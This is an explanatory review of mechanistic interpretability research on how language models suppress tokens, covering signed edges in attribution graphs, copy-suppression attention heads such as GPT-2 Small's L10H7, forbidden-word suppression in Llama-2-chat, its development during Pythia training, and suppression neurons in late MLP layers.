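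For every node that isn't an input or an error node, the incoming edges add up to the node's total input, apart from constant terms. A negative edge to a feature means that the source inhibits it. Ameisen and colleagues' graph for the acronym "DAG" has both positive and negative edges. The largest listed input to the "say DA_" feature is +0.098, from a feature for the word "digital", and the most negative is −0.020, from a feature labelled "say a short acronym". The absolute values of the listed inputs add up to about 1, so these numbers appear to be signed shares of the total. Two error nodes contribute −0.010 each. Error nodes can inhibit or suppress as features do, but no concept can be named as the cause.

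The meaning of a negative edge to a logit depends on whether the logit is mean-centred. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) applies the same algorithm to Qwen-3, a family of open models, and defines a logit node's vector as the token's unembedding vector minus the mean unembedding vector. A negative edge from a feature to "football" then means that the feature directly lowers the centred logit of "football", which does not necessarily lower the token's probability.

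Many suppressed tokens have no node at all. By default, circuit-tracer includes only the most likely tokens, up to the number needed to cover 95 per cent of the probability and never more than ten. In the cases that Ameisen and colleagues studied, fewer than three were enough. If a feature has pushed a token's probability close to zero, the default graph will probably leave the token out, along with the negative edge that helped put it there. To study that suppression, a researcher has to add the token as a target by hand. (Features that are inactive because other features inhibit them are also missing by default.)

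The edges are exact for the simplified model, but they don't measure how a feature changes attention patterns, because those stay frozen. One backward pass per target node computes all of its incoming edges. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* limits the calculation to the 7,500 most influential features and reports that computing a graph takes a few seconds for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and a minute or two for one with 14 billion.

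### Grouping features into concept nodes

A graph of hundreds of features is hard to read, so researchers group features with similar roles into concept nodes, which Ameisen and colleagues call supernodes. In the acronym example, three features respond to the word "Digital" in different cases and contexts. Researchers can treat them as one node with little loss because only the word's first letter, D, matters for this prompt, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes.

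Ameisen and colleagues generally want the members of a group to excite one another and to affect later nodes with the same sign. They calculate the edge between two groups by adding up the edges from all members of the source group and taking a weighted average over the members of the target group. If one member has an edge of +0.9 to a logit and another has −0.8, the group's edge is +0.1, so the group seems almost irrelevant to the logit even though it contains a strong promoter and a strong suppressor. Turning down the whole group in an experiment would be equally misleading, because the two changes would mostly cancel.

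Features about the same topic can have influences of opposite sign on the same token. For example, two features about basketball might both promote "basketball", while one promotes "football" and the other suppresses it. They could share a concept node in an explanation of why the model predicts "basketball", but would need separate nodes if the predicted token were "football".

Grouping also involves judgement. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering features automatically by their decoder vectors or connections, but found no method that covered all the groupings they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes another clustering technique to reduce the manual work. Whichever method is used, it is easy to check the sign of each member's edge to the target before labelling the group.

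### The influence score has no sign

Before anyone groups features, an algorithm usually prunes the graph, keeping the nodes and edges with the highest influence scores. Ameisen and colleagues calculate the score in three steps:

1. Replace every edge weight with its absolute value.
2. Divide each edge into a node by the sum of all edges into that node, so that they add up to one.
3. For each route from a node to a logit, multiply the resulting shares along the route, then add up the products over all routes.

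If there are several logit nodes, each is weighted by its token's probability. By default, the algorithm keeps enough nodes to preserve about 80 per cent of the total influence, then enough edges to preserve about 98 per cent of the influence that remains. This typically leaves about 10 per cent of the nodes and 0.2 per cent of the edges.

Because the calculation discards signs at the start, a high score means only that a node has strong connections leading to the output. The node may promote the target, suppress it, or do both through different routes. Ameisen and colleagues checked the scores against ablations and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another and the effect of ablating the first. But they used the absolute value of the ablation effect, so the result supports the scores only as a measure of the influence's size, not its sign.

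An algorithm could set negative edges to zero instead of taking absolute values. The score would then count only routes whose edges are all positive. A node that acts on the target only through a single negative edge would get a score of zero, however strongly it suppressed the token, and pruning would remove it.

Edges can be pruned by absolute weight without losing the signs of those that remain. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* removes edges whose absolute weight is below a threshold and leaves the other weights unchanged. In Ameisen and colleagues' published pseudocode, however, the pruning function builds its output from the matrix of absolute values, although their interactive graphs do show negative edges. Anyone reimplementing the method to study suppression should restore the original signed weights after pruning.

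### One node, two routes

A small invented graph shows how far the scores can diverge. A source feature s has a direct edge of −0.8 to the target logit. It also supplies +1.0 of the 2.0 total input to a feature m, and other positive edges supply the rest. The edge from m to the logit is +2.4, and s and m are the logit's only inputs. The activation of m is proportional to its input, and the target is the only logit node, with a weight of one.

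Removing s takes away its direct contribution of −0.8. It also halves m's input, and therefore m's activation, so m contributes 1.2 instead of 2.4.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect of s | edge from s to the logit | −0.8 |
| Effect of s through m | (1.0 / 2.0) × 2.4 | +1.2 |
| Total effect of s | −0.8 + 1.2 | +0.4 |
| Influence, absolute values | 0.8 / 3.2 + (2.4 / 3.2) × (1.0 / 2.0) | 0.625 |
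| Influence, negatives set to zero | 0 + (2.4 / 2.4) × (1.0 / 2.0) | 0.5 |

So s suppresses the target directly, but its total effect is to promote it. Neither influence score shows this. If the direct edge were +0.8 instead of −0.8, the total effect would be +2.0, five times as large, but the score based on absolute values would still be 0.625.

The total effect is also harder to estimate reliably than the direct effect. If attribution patching estimated the route through m at 0.7 instead of 1.2, the total would come out at −0.1 and s would get the wrong label. A threshold on m can change the total even more. Ameisen and colleagues use features that switch off when their input is below a threshold. If that threshold were 1.2 for m, removing s would reduce m's input to 1.0 and switch it off. The logit would lose the whole 2.4 and gain back 0.8, so the total effect of s would be +1.6.

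Real models contain nodes like s. Kramár and colleagues highlight two components that plain attribution patching missed and GradDrop recovered, whose direct effects were about 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects. In each case, the indirect effect must have the opposite sign and cancel most of the direct effect. Ameisen and colleagues also report that features often influence one another through several routes, sometimes with different signs. A negative edge to a logit therefore does not guarantee that the node lowers the logit overall. Neither paper estimates how often the direct and total effects have opposite signs.

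### Sign conventions

Even when two researchers measure the same effect, they may report it with opposite signs. Kramár and colleagues start from the normal run and measure the change when they replace a component's output with its output on the other prompt. In his post *Attribution Patching*, Neel Nanda starts from the run on the other prompt, which he calls corrupted, and estimates the change from restoring the component's normal output. If a component adds 1 to the logit of "Mary" on the normal prompt and nothing on the corrupted one, Kramár and colleagues' formula gives −1 and Nanda's gives +1. (Kramár and colleagues then take the absolute value, because they want to rank components by importance.)

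A contribution and the change caused by ablation have opposite signs, as long as both refer to the same effect and the same replacement. If ablating feature A reduces the activity of feature B, the edge from A to B is excitatory, even though the measured change is negative. Using the loss as the metric reverses the sign again, because promoting the correct token lowers the loss.

A label such as "suppressing" is complete once it settles four things:

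1. **The target measure.** This can be a token's logit, its log-probability, a logit difference or the loss.
2. **The reference.** For a logit, the comparison may be with the average token or a particular rival. For an ablation, it also matters whether the replacement was zero, an average or the output on another prompt.
3. **Direct or total effect.** A direct effect also needs a list of what counts as a node, because an attribution graph includes routes through attention heads that direct logit attribution leaves out.
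4. **The sign convention.** A positive number can mean that the component adds to the measure, or that the measure rises when a researcher removes the component.

Compared with when it is inactive on this prompt, feature s changes the target's mean-centred logit by −0.8 directly and by +0.4 in total, where a positive number means that s raises the logit.

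## How do attention heads suppress tokens?

The best-understood suppressing components are two attention heads in GPT-2 Small. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found them while studying how the model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct continuation is "Mary", the indirect object of "gave", so they call the task indirect object identification. A model can solve it by outputting the name that appears only once in the sentence.

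"Interpretability in the Wild" tested GPT-2 Small on 100,000 prompts, made by filling 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. The model gave the correct name a higher logit than the repeated name 99.3 per cent of the time, and the difference between the two logits averaged 3.56.

Wang and colleagues traced most of this behaviour to a circuit of 26 heads. Name mover heads attend to "Mary" and raise its logit. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, "John") attend to the second "John" and make the name movers attend to "Mary" instead of "John". An S-inhibition head can therefore make "John" less likely without directly lowering its logit.

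### Two heads that wrote against the right name

To find the heads that act directly on the output, the researchers used path patching, which replaces a head's output along chosen routes with its output on another prompt and leaves its other routes unchanged. Here the other prompt was the same sentence with three unrelated names. Patching the name movers, L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0 (L9H6 is layer 9, head 6, counting from zero), sharply reduced the logit difference between "Mary" and "John". Patching L10H7 and L11H10 sharply increased it, so these two heads normally lower the right answer's logit relative to the wrong one's. Both were hard to detect with Zhang and Nanda's probability metric.

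Wang and colleagues named these heads negative name movers because they behave like name movers with the sign reversed. To show this, the researchers calculated what each head would add to the logits if it attended only to a single name. For the name movers, that name was among the five most promoted tokens more than 95 per cent of the time. When the researchers flipped the sign of the OV matrix for the negative name movers, the name was in the top five 98 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for an average head in the same test.

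Oddly, some heads in trained models reliably lower the correct answer's logit. Wang and colleagues speculated that these heads help the model hedge, but it is still unknown whether they exist to improve calibration.

Around the same time, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, found something similar in much larger models. They studied induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. If a text contains "Mr Dursley" and later reaches "Mr" again, an induction head attends to the token that followed the first "Mr" and raises its logit. The researchers gave each head an attention score for attending to the right token and a copying score for raising that token's logit. In their models with more than 16 layers (2.7 and 13 billion parameters), a few heads had high attention scores but negative copying scores, meaning they lowered the token's logit.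 Olsson and colleagues listed these heads under "Unexplained Curiosities", and other researchers now call them anti-induction heads.

### Copy suppression

McDougall and colleagues argue that negative name movers and anti-induction heads are instances of one mechanism, copy suppression. The "love" and "war" example shows the mechanism's three steps. Earlier layers predict a token that already appears in the text, then the late head, L10H7, attends back to that token and lowers its logit.

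This explains why L10H7 does harm on the indirect object task. The name movers raise "Mary", "Mary" is in the text, and L10H7 lowers it again, though not by enough to change the model's top prediction. The head's attention to "Mary" also depends on the name movers, as the account requires. When McDougall and colleagues replaced the input that L10H7 receives from the name movers with the one from a prompt about unrelated people, its attention to "Mary" exceeded its attention to the first "John" by only 0.08. (If the earlier copying disappears, so does the suppression, which makes these heads one source of self-repair.)

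In GPT-2 and Pythia models, heads that suppressed the copied name in the indirect object task also tended to suppress tokens in repeated random sequences. L10H7 ranked first for suppression in both tasks. Random tokens have no grammar, so a head specialised in indirect objects probably couldn't do this.

The same behaviour can help on ordinary text. After "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess", the earlier layers of GPT-2 Small predict "Adobe", but the next word is "passwords". McDougall and colleagues checked how typical such cases are in OpenWebText, an open imitation of GPT-2's training data. They replaced L10H7's output with its average and sampled from the 5 per cent of predictions where the head had been most useful. That 5 per cent accounts for half of the head's total reduction in loss.

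A sampled prediction counted as copy suppression if it met three conditions, one for each step:

- Just before L10H7, the logit lens showed a token from the text among the model's ten likeliest candidates.
- That token was one of the two to which the head attended most.
- It was among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most.

Eighty per cent of the sample qualified by this test. The researchers drew the sample from the 5 per cent of predictions in which the head helped most, so we can't infer from this figure what the head does in the other 95 per cent.

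### Evidence from the weights

The researchers also used L10H7's OV matrix to calculate what the head outputs for every token in the vocabulary, without running the model on any text. They passed each token's embedding through the first MLP layer (GPT-2 Small seems to rely on that layer's output to identify tokens), then through the head's OV matrix and the unembedding. This produced a table of 50,257 columns, each listing what the head adds to every logit when it attends to one token.

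In a copy-suppressing head, the diagonal entries, which give each token's effect on its own logit, should be strongly negative. The diagonal entry was among the ten most negative in its column for 84.70 per cent of tokens, and in the lowest 5 per cent of its column for 98.86 per cent. Many of the tokens that the head failed to suppress were function words such as "of", "this" and "the".

Real text gave similar results. When the head put more than 10 per cent of its attention on a token, that token was among the ten it suppressed most in 78.24 per cent of cases. McDougall and colleagues found that in 42 per cent of cases the attended token was in the bottom ten but was not the lowest. In 90 per cent of those, the lowest token was a variant of it, such as a plural, a capitalised form or a word with the same root. In a passage that mentions "prisons", for instance, the head suppresses "prison"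 most. The researchers suspect that the head suppresses whole families of related tokens, which is a broader mechanism than the three steps describe.

The test of the QK matrix covers the second step, attention. It measures which token in the vocabulary L10H7 would attend to most if the residual stream contained only the unembedding vector of a single token, such as "love", as if the model were predicting only that token. For 95.72 per cent of tokens, L10H7 would attend most to the predicted token itself.

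GPT-2 Small uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, so a head that simply attends to earlier copies of the current token might also pass the test. To check for this, the researchers repeated the test with the current token's processed embedding in place of the predicted token's unembedding vector. The match was much weaker, which suggests that L10H7 responds to the model's prediction and not just to repetition.

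This account of attention explains less in real text, where the residual stream holds much more than one predicted token. On predictions where the head matters most, McDougall and colleagues removed everything from its query except the unembedding vector of the token it was attending to. In many cases, its attention to that token dropped substantially. Another part of the residual stream, orthogonal to the unembedding vector, therefore also affects where the head attends. The researchers don't know what that part represents.

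### What the 76.9 per cent measures

The best-known figure from this work is that copy suppression explains 76.9 per cent of what L10H7 does. It comes from an ablation that removes everything the head does except copy suppression, in two steps. The first step keeps the head's output from only the 5 per cent of context tokens that the logit lens rates as most likely to come next, and replaces the output from the rest with averages. The second step keeps only the part of each remaining token's output that lies along that token's own unembedding vector, and only if that part is negative. If the head attends to "love", the ablation can therefore keep only an output that lowers the logit for "love", which also affects tokens with similar unembedding vectors.

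The researchers then compared this stripped-down head with no head at all:

share explained = 1 − (average KL divergence with the stripped-down head / average KL divergence with the head's output replaced by its average)

Both divergences measure how far the predictions move from the intact model's. For example, if replacing the head's whole output shifted the predictions by 0.100 nats on average and the stripped-down version shifted them by 0.023, the share explained would be 77 per cent. The calculation covers only L10H7's direct effect on the logits, which accounts for most of its effect on the loss.

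The figure is a share of the head's direct influence on the output probabilities, and other measures give different results. The stripped-down head preserves 82 per cent of the effect by average change in loss, but only 45 per cent by the size of the change on each prediction. The second measure doesn't let help in one place cancel harm in another, and L10H7 hurts almost as many predictions as it helps, although its average effect is beneficial.

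L10H7 scored higher on this test than any other head in the last three layers of GPT-2 Small. But the procedure also preserved more than half of the effect of many of those other heads, so a high score is less distinctive than it looks. The result is most convincing alongside the evidence from the weights, which is specific to suppression.

The ablation also uses the head's attention weights from the real model. It shows that most of the head's output is copy suppression, given where the head attends, but it doesn't predict how strongly the head will attend to "love" in a particular sentence. When McDougall and colleagues recalculated the attention from the predicted tokens alone, they recovered only 25 per cent of the effect. Adding related tokens and fitting two extra numbers for every token in the vocabulary raised this to 61 per cent. They acknowledge they can't explain precisely when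 copy suppression happens or how strong it is.

### Falsehoods or copies?

Copy suppression can also explain how these heads behave on false statements, without assuming that they respond to falsehood itself. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu et al., 2024) used prompts that contradict what the model has learned, such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can copy "Google" or recall "Apple". In GPT-2 Small, heads L10H7 and L11H10 favoured the true answer most. They attended mainly to the false answer, which surprised the researchers but is what copy suppression predicts.

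When the researchers multiplied such heads' attention to the false word, the share of true answers rose to about half in GPT-2 Small. The same was true in the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, using other heads. Taken alone, this result suggests that the heads help the model tell the truth.

Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, tested that conclusion by also giving the models true statements. If the prompt says that Apple developed the iPhone, a head that suppresses copies should suppress "Apple", while a head that suppresses only falsehoods should not. Strengthening the heads could suppress correct answers stated in the prompt, which favoured copy suppression. Strengthening them is therefore a poor way to make a model more truthful, because it helps only when the copied text is false.

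### When an instruction forbids a word

Unlike the prompts in the examples so far, those in *Forbidden Facts* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) forbid a word. The researchers instructed Llama-2-chat, a family of open chat models from Meta, to complete a fact, such as "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of", truthfully and in a single word, without saying the forbidden word. Forbidding the correct answer ("California") reduced its odds more than a thousandfold on average, compared with forbidding a wrong one ("Florida").

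The researchers split the 7-billion-parameter model into 1,057 components: 1,024 attention heads, 32 MLP layers and the initial embedding. Starting from the run in which "Florida" was forbidden, they swapped in each component's output from the run in which "California" was forbidden, and measured how much the log-odds of "California" fell. They kept all other components fixed, so this measured only direct effects. Swapping the top 35 components together (28 attention heads and seven MLP layers) reproduced the full suppression.

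The ten most important heads gave the forbidden word 19.64 per cent of their attention on average, while the other heads gave it 0.86 per cent. The top ten heads' OV matrices also tended to lower the logit of whatever token the heads attended to. Wang, Wang and colleagues scored this by taking a token's effect on its own logit and subtracting its average effect on other tokens' logits. The mean score was −1.22 for the top ten heads and +0.12 for the rest.

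These heads attended more to the forbidden word when it was the right answer than when it was a wrong one. In copy suppression, attention also depends on what the model is about to predict. But the resemblance is limited, because the heads in Llama-2 varied much more than a single mechanism would suggest. The top head gave the forbidden word 57.1 per cent of its attention, while another in the group of 35 gave it 0.04 per cent. The researchers couldn't fully explain the attention mechanism of even one suppressing head.

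The heads can suppress a correct answer even when the prompt doesn't forbid it. When the prompt began "You are an obedient assistant" and forbade the irrelevant word "floor", the model answered "California" with a probability of 96.3 per cent. Changing the opening to "You are an obedient assistant from California" lowered that probability to 17.7 per cent, and the top answer became "San Francisco", which is wrong. Restoring just the top suppressing head's output from the unaltered prompt made "California" the top answer again, at 37.3 per cent. It was enough that "California" appeared in the text and was also the answer the model was about to give, which are the conditions for copy suppression.

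### Suppression develops later than copying

All of these experiments use finished models. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) studied how suppression develops, using snapshots of the Pythia models saved during training. On the indirect object task, the models start near chance, get worse, and then recover. The 160-million-parameter model was at its worst at step 2,000 of 143,000, when it gave "Mary" a higher logit than "John" on only 31.7 per cent of prompts and the average logit difference was −0.753. By the end of training, the average difference had risen to +3.790.

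The dip isn't visible in the overall loss, which fell steadily from 3.73 to 2.68 on a fixed sample of text between steps 1,000 and 10,000. It doesn't seem to be a fluke, because it also appeared in all nine further training runs of the same size, with an average low point of 27.7 per cent.

At the low point, some heads are already copying the repeated name. Dahiya and Blondin picked heads that seemed to worsen the model's choice between the names, then checked them on new prompts. When they replaced the heads' outputs with averages from prompts in which no name was repeated, the logit difference rose by 0.804. When they replaced only what these heads read at the first "John" with another name, the heads promoted that name. This shows that the heads copy the name they read rather than raising "John" for some unrelated reason.

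To find the head that later suppresses "John", the researchers started from the end of training. They replaced each head's output with its average, one head at a time, and selected the head whose replacement reduced the logit difference most. In the finished models, the selected heads attend strongly to the second "John" and lower its logit. The researchers then traced these heads back to the low point, where they had almost no effect.

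| Pythia model | Selected head | Attention to the second "John" (low point → end of training) | Logit difference at the low point (before → after transplant) | Share of the total improvement recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | L8H9 | 0.9% → 93.4% | −0.753 → +0.849 | 35.3% |
| 410M | L12H12 | 6.2% → 33.6% | −0.702 → +1.876 | 67.9% |
| 1B | L11H0 | 1.4% → 52.7% | −0.543 → +0.984 | 40.5% |

The last two columns show the results of a transplant, in which Dahiya and Blondin copied the head's weights from the end of training into the same head at the low point and left the rest of the early model unchanged. The share recovered is the gain in logit difference from the transplant divided by the gain from the low point to the end of training. For the 160M model, that is (0.849 + 0.753) / (3.790 + 0.753), or 35.3 per cent. At all three model sizes, replacing one head's weights was enough to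 make the early model favour the right name on most prompts.

The heads account for only part of the recovery. In the finished 160M model, replacing L8H9's output with its average lowers the logit difference by 2.66, but the model still favours the right name on 78 per cent of prompts.

It is also unclear how closely these heads correspond to L10H7. On this task, L10H7 attends to "Mary" and lowers the correct answer, while the Pythia heads attend to the second "John" and lower the wrong one. In GPT-2 Small, S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", and they act by changing where other heads attend. The Pythia heads do lower "John" directly, but the replacement and the transplant both measure total effects, so some of the 35 to 68 per cent could come from changes in where later heads attend.

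Dahiya and Blondin don't know why copying develops first, but they suggest that suppression may become useful only once there is copying to suppress. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) complicates that idea. It found a copy-suppressing head in small models trained to sort lists. That head works in parallel with the copying head and doesn't receive its output, so at least in that setting, suppression can't be a reaction to an earlier head's prediction. The head seems to slightly adjust what the copying head does.

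The copying heads can remain strong as the model improves. *From Copying to Composition* (2026), which also tracks the competition between copied and correct answers during training, found that copying heads had equally large effects after 168 billion and 1,049 billion training tokens, even though other heads had come to determine the answer. If the same is true of Pythia, a fully trained model that answers correctly may still contain strong copying heads that other components outweigh.

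### How far does this extend to larger models?

The detailed account of copy suppression covers one head in a model with 117 million parameters. McDougall and colleagues repeated their test of the QK matrix on GPT-2 Medium, the next size up. The two heads that stood out were among the three that worked most strongly against the correct name on the indirect object task. They also found weaker copy suppression in Pythia models, which use separate matrices to embed and unembed tokens, so the mechanism isn't just a side effect of GPT-2 using one matrix for both. But they say they lack a mechanistic understanding of copy suppression in larger models.

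Copy suppression seems to develop consistently as Pythia models train. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) reports that copy suppression heads emerge at similar points in training across model sizes. Dahiya and Blondin found signs of the early dip in Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, in two GPT-2 models and in the open model OLMo. In the largest Pythia models and OLMo, though, they changed the model's internal state at the repeated name without identifying a suppressing head.

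Evidence from other model families is mixed. In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiments with false statements. They first had to clean the data, because GPT-2 Small's top prediction was the true answer on only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts it had supposedly answered correctly. On the cleaned data, the main findings held for GPT-2 Small and the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. In Llama 3.1 8B, the heads were much less specialised. One head strongly favoured the copied falsehood, but support for the true answer was spread over many heads, with no obvious counterpart to L10H7.

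In Llama-2-chat, by contrast, the number of components needed to suppress a forbidden word hardly changed with model size. It was 35 with 7 billion parameters, 36 with 13 billion and 34 with 70 billion. This is evidence that a small group of components can suppress a word even in a large model, but it doesn't show that they do so by copy suppression.

The most recent evidence comes from *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026), which studies how Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, responds when a negation in the prompt makes the original answer wrong. The researchers selected five heads in the 12-billion-parameter model and replaced their outputs at the last position with those from the prompt without the negation. This moved the gap between the original answer and the alternative by 21.4 per cent on a normalised scale, compared with 2.1 per cent for random sets of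 heads from the same layers. In the 4-billion-parameter model, five separately selected heads moved the gap by 29.5 per cent, but random sets moved it by 12.0 per cent.

For one of the heads in the larger model, the researchers restored only the part of its output that came from answer tokens. The original answer became about 14 per cent more likely (0.129 nats), and the alternative became slightly less likely. This is consistent with a head that attends to an answer in the text and suppresses it. But the comparison is with the prompt without the negation, so the result would look the same if the head normally promoted the original answer and did so less when the prompt contained a negation.

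## Do neurons and learned features suppress tokens?

Early work suggested that neurons mostly don't suppress tokens. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) argued that MLP layers raise the logits of some tokens, and that other tokens become less likely without having their own logits lowered. Later studies found many neurons that do lower tokens' logits. Much of the disagreement arises because the studies counted different things.

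### The case for promotion

Geva and colleagues wrote an MLP layer's output as a sum with one term for each neuron, and multiplied each term by the unembedding to get the neuron's score for every token:

score for a token = activation × (neuron's output vector · token's unembedding column)

A positive score is read as raising the token's probability and a negative score as lowering it, although whether the probability rises or falls also depends on the scores that other tokens receive.

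To find out what the output vectors represent, they sampled 280 of them from GPT-2 and a model trained on Wikipedia. Graduate students looked for patterns among the 30 tokens with the highest dot products with each vector. For one GPT-2 vector, the top tokens included "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda". In GPT-2, the students could link 37 per cent of the tokens to some concept, compared with 16 per cent for random vectors. The analysis did not cover the tokens with the lowest dot products, so it could only show what a neuron promotes.

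In a separate experiment, Geva and colleagues compared promotion with suppression, using 2,000 examples and a larger, 24-layer GPT-2. They used the logit lens to find layers where the model's final answer rose to first place and stayed there, and layers where the leading token dropped the most places. For each layer, they recorded that token's scores from the ten neurons with the largest outputs.

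| Event in GPT-2 | Highest score | Mean score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A token rises to first place | 8.5 | 1.3 | −4.9 |
| The leading token falls behind | 4.0 | 0.1 | −3.6 |

The falling tokens had a mean score close to zero. Geva and colleagues concluded that these tokens fall because competing tokens rise, since the mean should be clearly negative if neurons demoted tokens mainly by suppressing them. The mean for falling tokens was also close to zero in the Wikipedia model, at −0.01.

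The same table also contains strong suppression. A typical falling token received −3.6 from one of the ten neurons and +4.0 from another, which largely cancel in the mean. A token with a positive raw score can also fall relative to others. If the ten neurons added 0.5 on average across the vocabulary, a token that received 0.1 would fall relative to the average token. The ten neurons are also a small part of a layer with 4,096. Randomly chosen neurons had scores much closer to zero, but thousands of small effects can add up.

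Promoting some tokens can make others less likely. Geva and colleagues increased the activations of ten neurons in GPT-2 that promote words such as "safe" and "thank". On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the share of toxic completions fell from 58.5 to 30.8 per cent. Banning a list of words reduced it only to 46.9 per cent. This shows what an intervention can achieve, but the model may not use these neurons this way by itself. The ten neurons may also have lowered the logits of some toxic words.

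Even in this study, promotion didn't dominate in the last two layers of GPT-2, where some of the neurons with the largest outputs strongly lowered the score of the leading token. Geva and colleagues traced the most extreme scores to small groups that make up 1.7 per cent of the neurons. Some of these promote rare tokens and others common ones, and they act mostly on very short inputs or easy predictions.

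### Neurons that lower the token they detect

*Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) examines both the tokens that neurons promote most and those they suppress most in OPT, a family of open models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT neurons never have negative activations, so a neuron's direct effect on a given token's logit never changes sign.

The early layers of these models contain many token detectors, which are neurons that are active almost only on a handful of tokens. These tokens are usually variants of one word. A neuron counted as a detector if it was active at least 95 per cent of the time when one of its tokens appeared, and if those tokens accounted for at least 95 per cent of its activity. The largest model had 5,351 such neurons.

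One token detector in layer 5 is active on "weather" and its variants. It promotes "patterns" and "conditions", which are sensible next words, but suppresses "weather" and "Weather". More than 80 per cent of the token detectors had output vectors that pointed away from the tokens that activated them, compared with about half expected for random output vectors.

Voita and colleagues think these neurons remove information about the current token. The residual stream at "weather" starts out holding the embedding of "weather" and has to end up holding a prediction of the next token. The information about "weather" therefore has to be removed along the way, and these neurons seem to do this explicitly. In copy suppression, a late head lowers a token's logit because earlier layers have predicted that token, whereas the "weather" neuron responds to the input and doesn't need such a prediction.

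The 80 per cent figure is a count of signs, not a measure of how strongly the neurons suppress tokens. The triggers weren't always among the tokens a neuron suppressed most, and later layers can still change the result, so it isn't clear how much less likely "weather" becomes in the final output.

### Sorting neurons by the shape of their effects

In later layers, a neuron's output has fewer layers left to pass through, so its direct effects on the logits are a better guide to what it does. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, multiplied each neuron's output vector by the unembedding matrix to get its effect on all 50,257 tokens. Three patterns kept recurring:

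- Prediction neurons raise the logits of a related set of tokens and leave most others nearly unchanged. One raises numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years.
- Suppression neurons lower the logits of a related set. One lowers tokens that contain an opening parenthesis.
- Partition neurons split the vocabulary in two. One raises tokens that begin with a space and lowers those that don't.

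Nobody has to read the lists of tokens to sort neurons this way, because the shape of the distribution is enough. Two statistics describe it:

skew = average of ((effect − mean effect) / standard deviation)³

kurtosis = average of ((effect − mean effect) / standard deviation)⁴

Cubing preserves the sign, so the skew is negative if a neuron strongly lowers a few tokens and positive if it strongly raises a few. The fourth power removes the sign and gives most of the weight to extreme values, so kurtosis is high if a neuron raises or lowers a few tokens far more than it affects the rest. A normal distribution has a skew of 0 and a kurtosis of 3. The invented neurons below act on a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens.

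| Type | Effect on the logits | Variance | Skew | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | +1 for 100 tokens, 0 for the rest | 0.01 | +9.8 | 98 |
| Suppression | −1 for 100 tokens, 0 for the rest | 0.01 | −9.8 | 98 |
| Partition | +1 for 5,000 tokens, −1 for the rest | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The prediction and suppression neurons have high kurtosis, which distinguishes them from the partition neuron, and their skew distinguishes them from each other. The partition neuron has high variance. An advantage of these statistics over raw logits is that adding a constant to all the effects doesn't change them.

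But skew and kurtosis also stay the same if every effect shrinks to a thousandth of its size, so a suppression neuron may suppress very little. Both measures count every token equally, including tokens that have no chance of coming next. The label describes a neuron's most extreme effects, so a prediction neuron that promotes years can still lower the logit of "love". The label also assumes a positive activation, but GPT-2's neurons can have slightly negative activations, which reverse the sign of every effect.

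Gurnee and colleagues applied these statistics to five GPT-2 Medium models trained from different random seeds. In all five, prediction neurons became more common after about the middle layer, but in the final layers suppression neurons suddenly outnumbered them by a wide margin. Five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters showed largely the same pattern, so the pattern doesn't depend on GPT-2 using one matrix for both embedding and unembedding.

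Suppression neurons were active far more often when the next token was one they suppress. A neuron that suppresses years, for instance, tends to be active just before a year like "1970". It then lowers the correct token's logit, which raises the loss if nothing else compensates. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that such neurons are active when a year is plausible but not certain. The model has many prediction and suppression neurons for the same kind of token, and if their errors are partly independent, combining them could give a better estimate of how likely a year is.

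That explanation is consistent with the fact that lowering a token's probability reduces the loss on average if the token comes next rarely enough. A neuron could be active before most years and still be active much more often before other tokens. To show that the neurons help, one would have to measure the loss with and without them over all the text on which they are active.

Gurnee and colleagues present their results as a refinement of the promotion view, saying that late MLP layers both promote and suppress tokens. This conflicts less with the results of Geva and colleagues than it seems to, since both studies found the most suppression at the very end of the network. Geva and colleagues also weighted neurons by their activity on real text, whereas Gurnee and colleagues classified them by their weights alone. A layer can therefore have many suppression neurons by the second measure but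 little suppression by the first, if those neurons are rarely active.

### The last layers

*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) applied the same classification to 11 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Phi families. Prediction neurons appeared around the midpoint of the network, peaked about 85 per cent of the way through and then declined. Suppression neurons were densest in the final layers of every model.

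The order in which the neuron types appear seems to be the same across model families, but their proportions vary a lot. Microsoft's Phi models had nearly 15 per cent prediction neurons and 25 per cent suppression neurons per layer, several times the densities in GPT-2 and Pythia.

*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) also counts these neurons in looped models, which run the same block of layers several times. Most of these models have the neurons mainly in the final layers, which run only once, after the loop. One model, Ouro, has them in the repeated block, where they act on every pass.

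Lad and colleagues suggest that suppression neurons might delete features the model no longer needs, lower the probability of invalid tokens, or adjust the model's confidence. Counting the neurons can't show which of these they do, because a neuron that removes an old feature from the residual stream will lower the logits of tokens aligned with that feature, whether or not those tokens were likely to come next.

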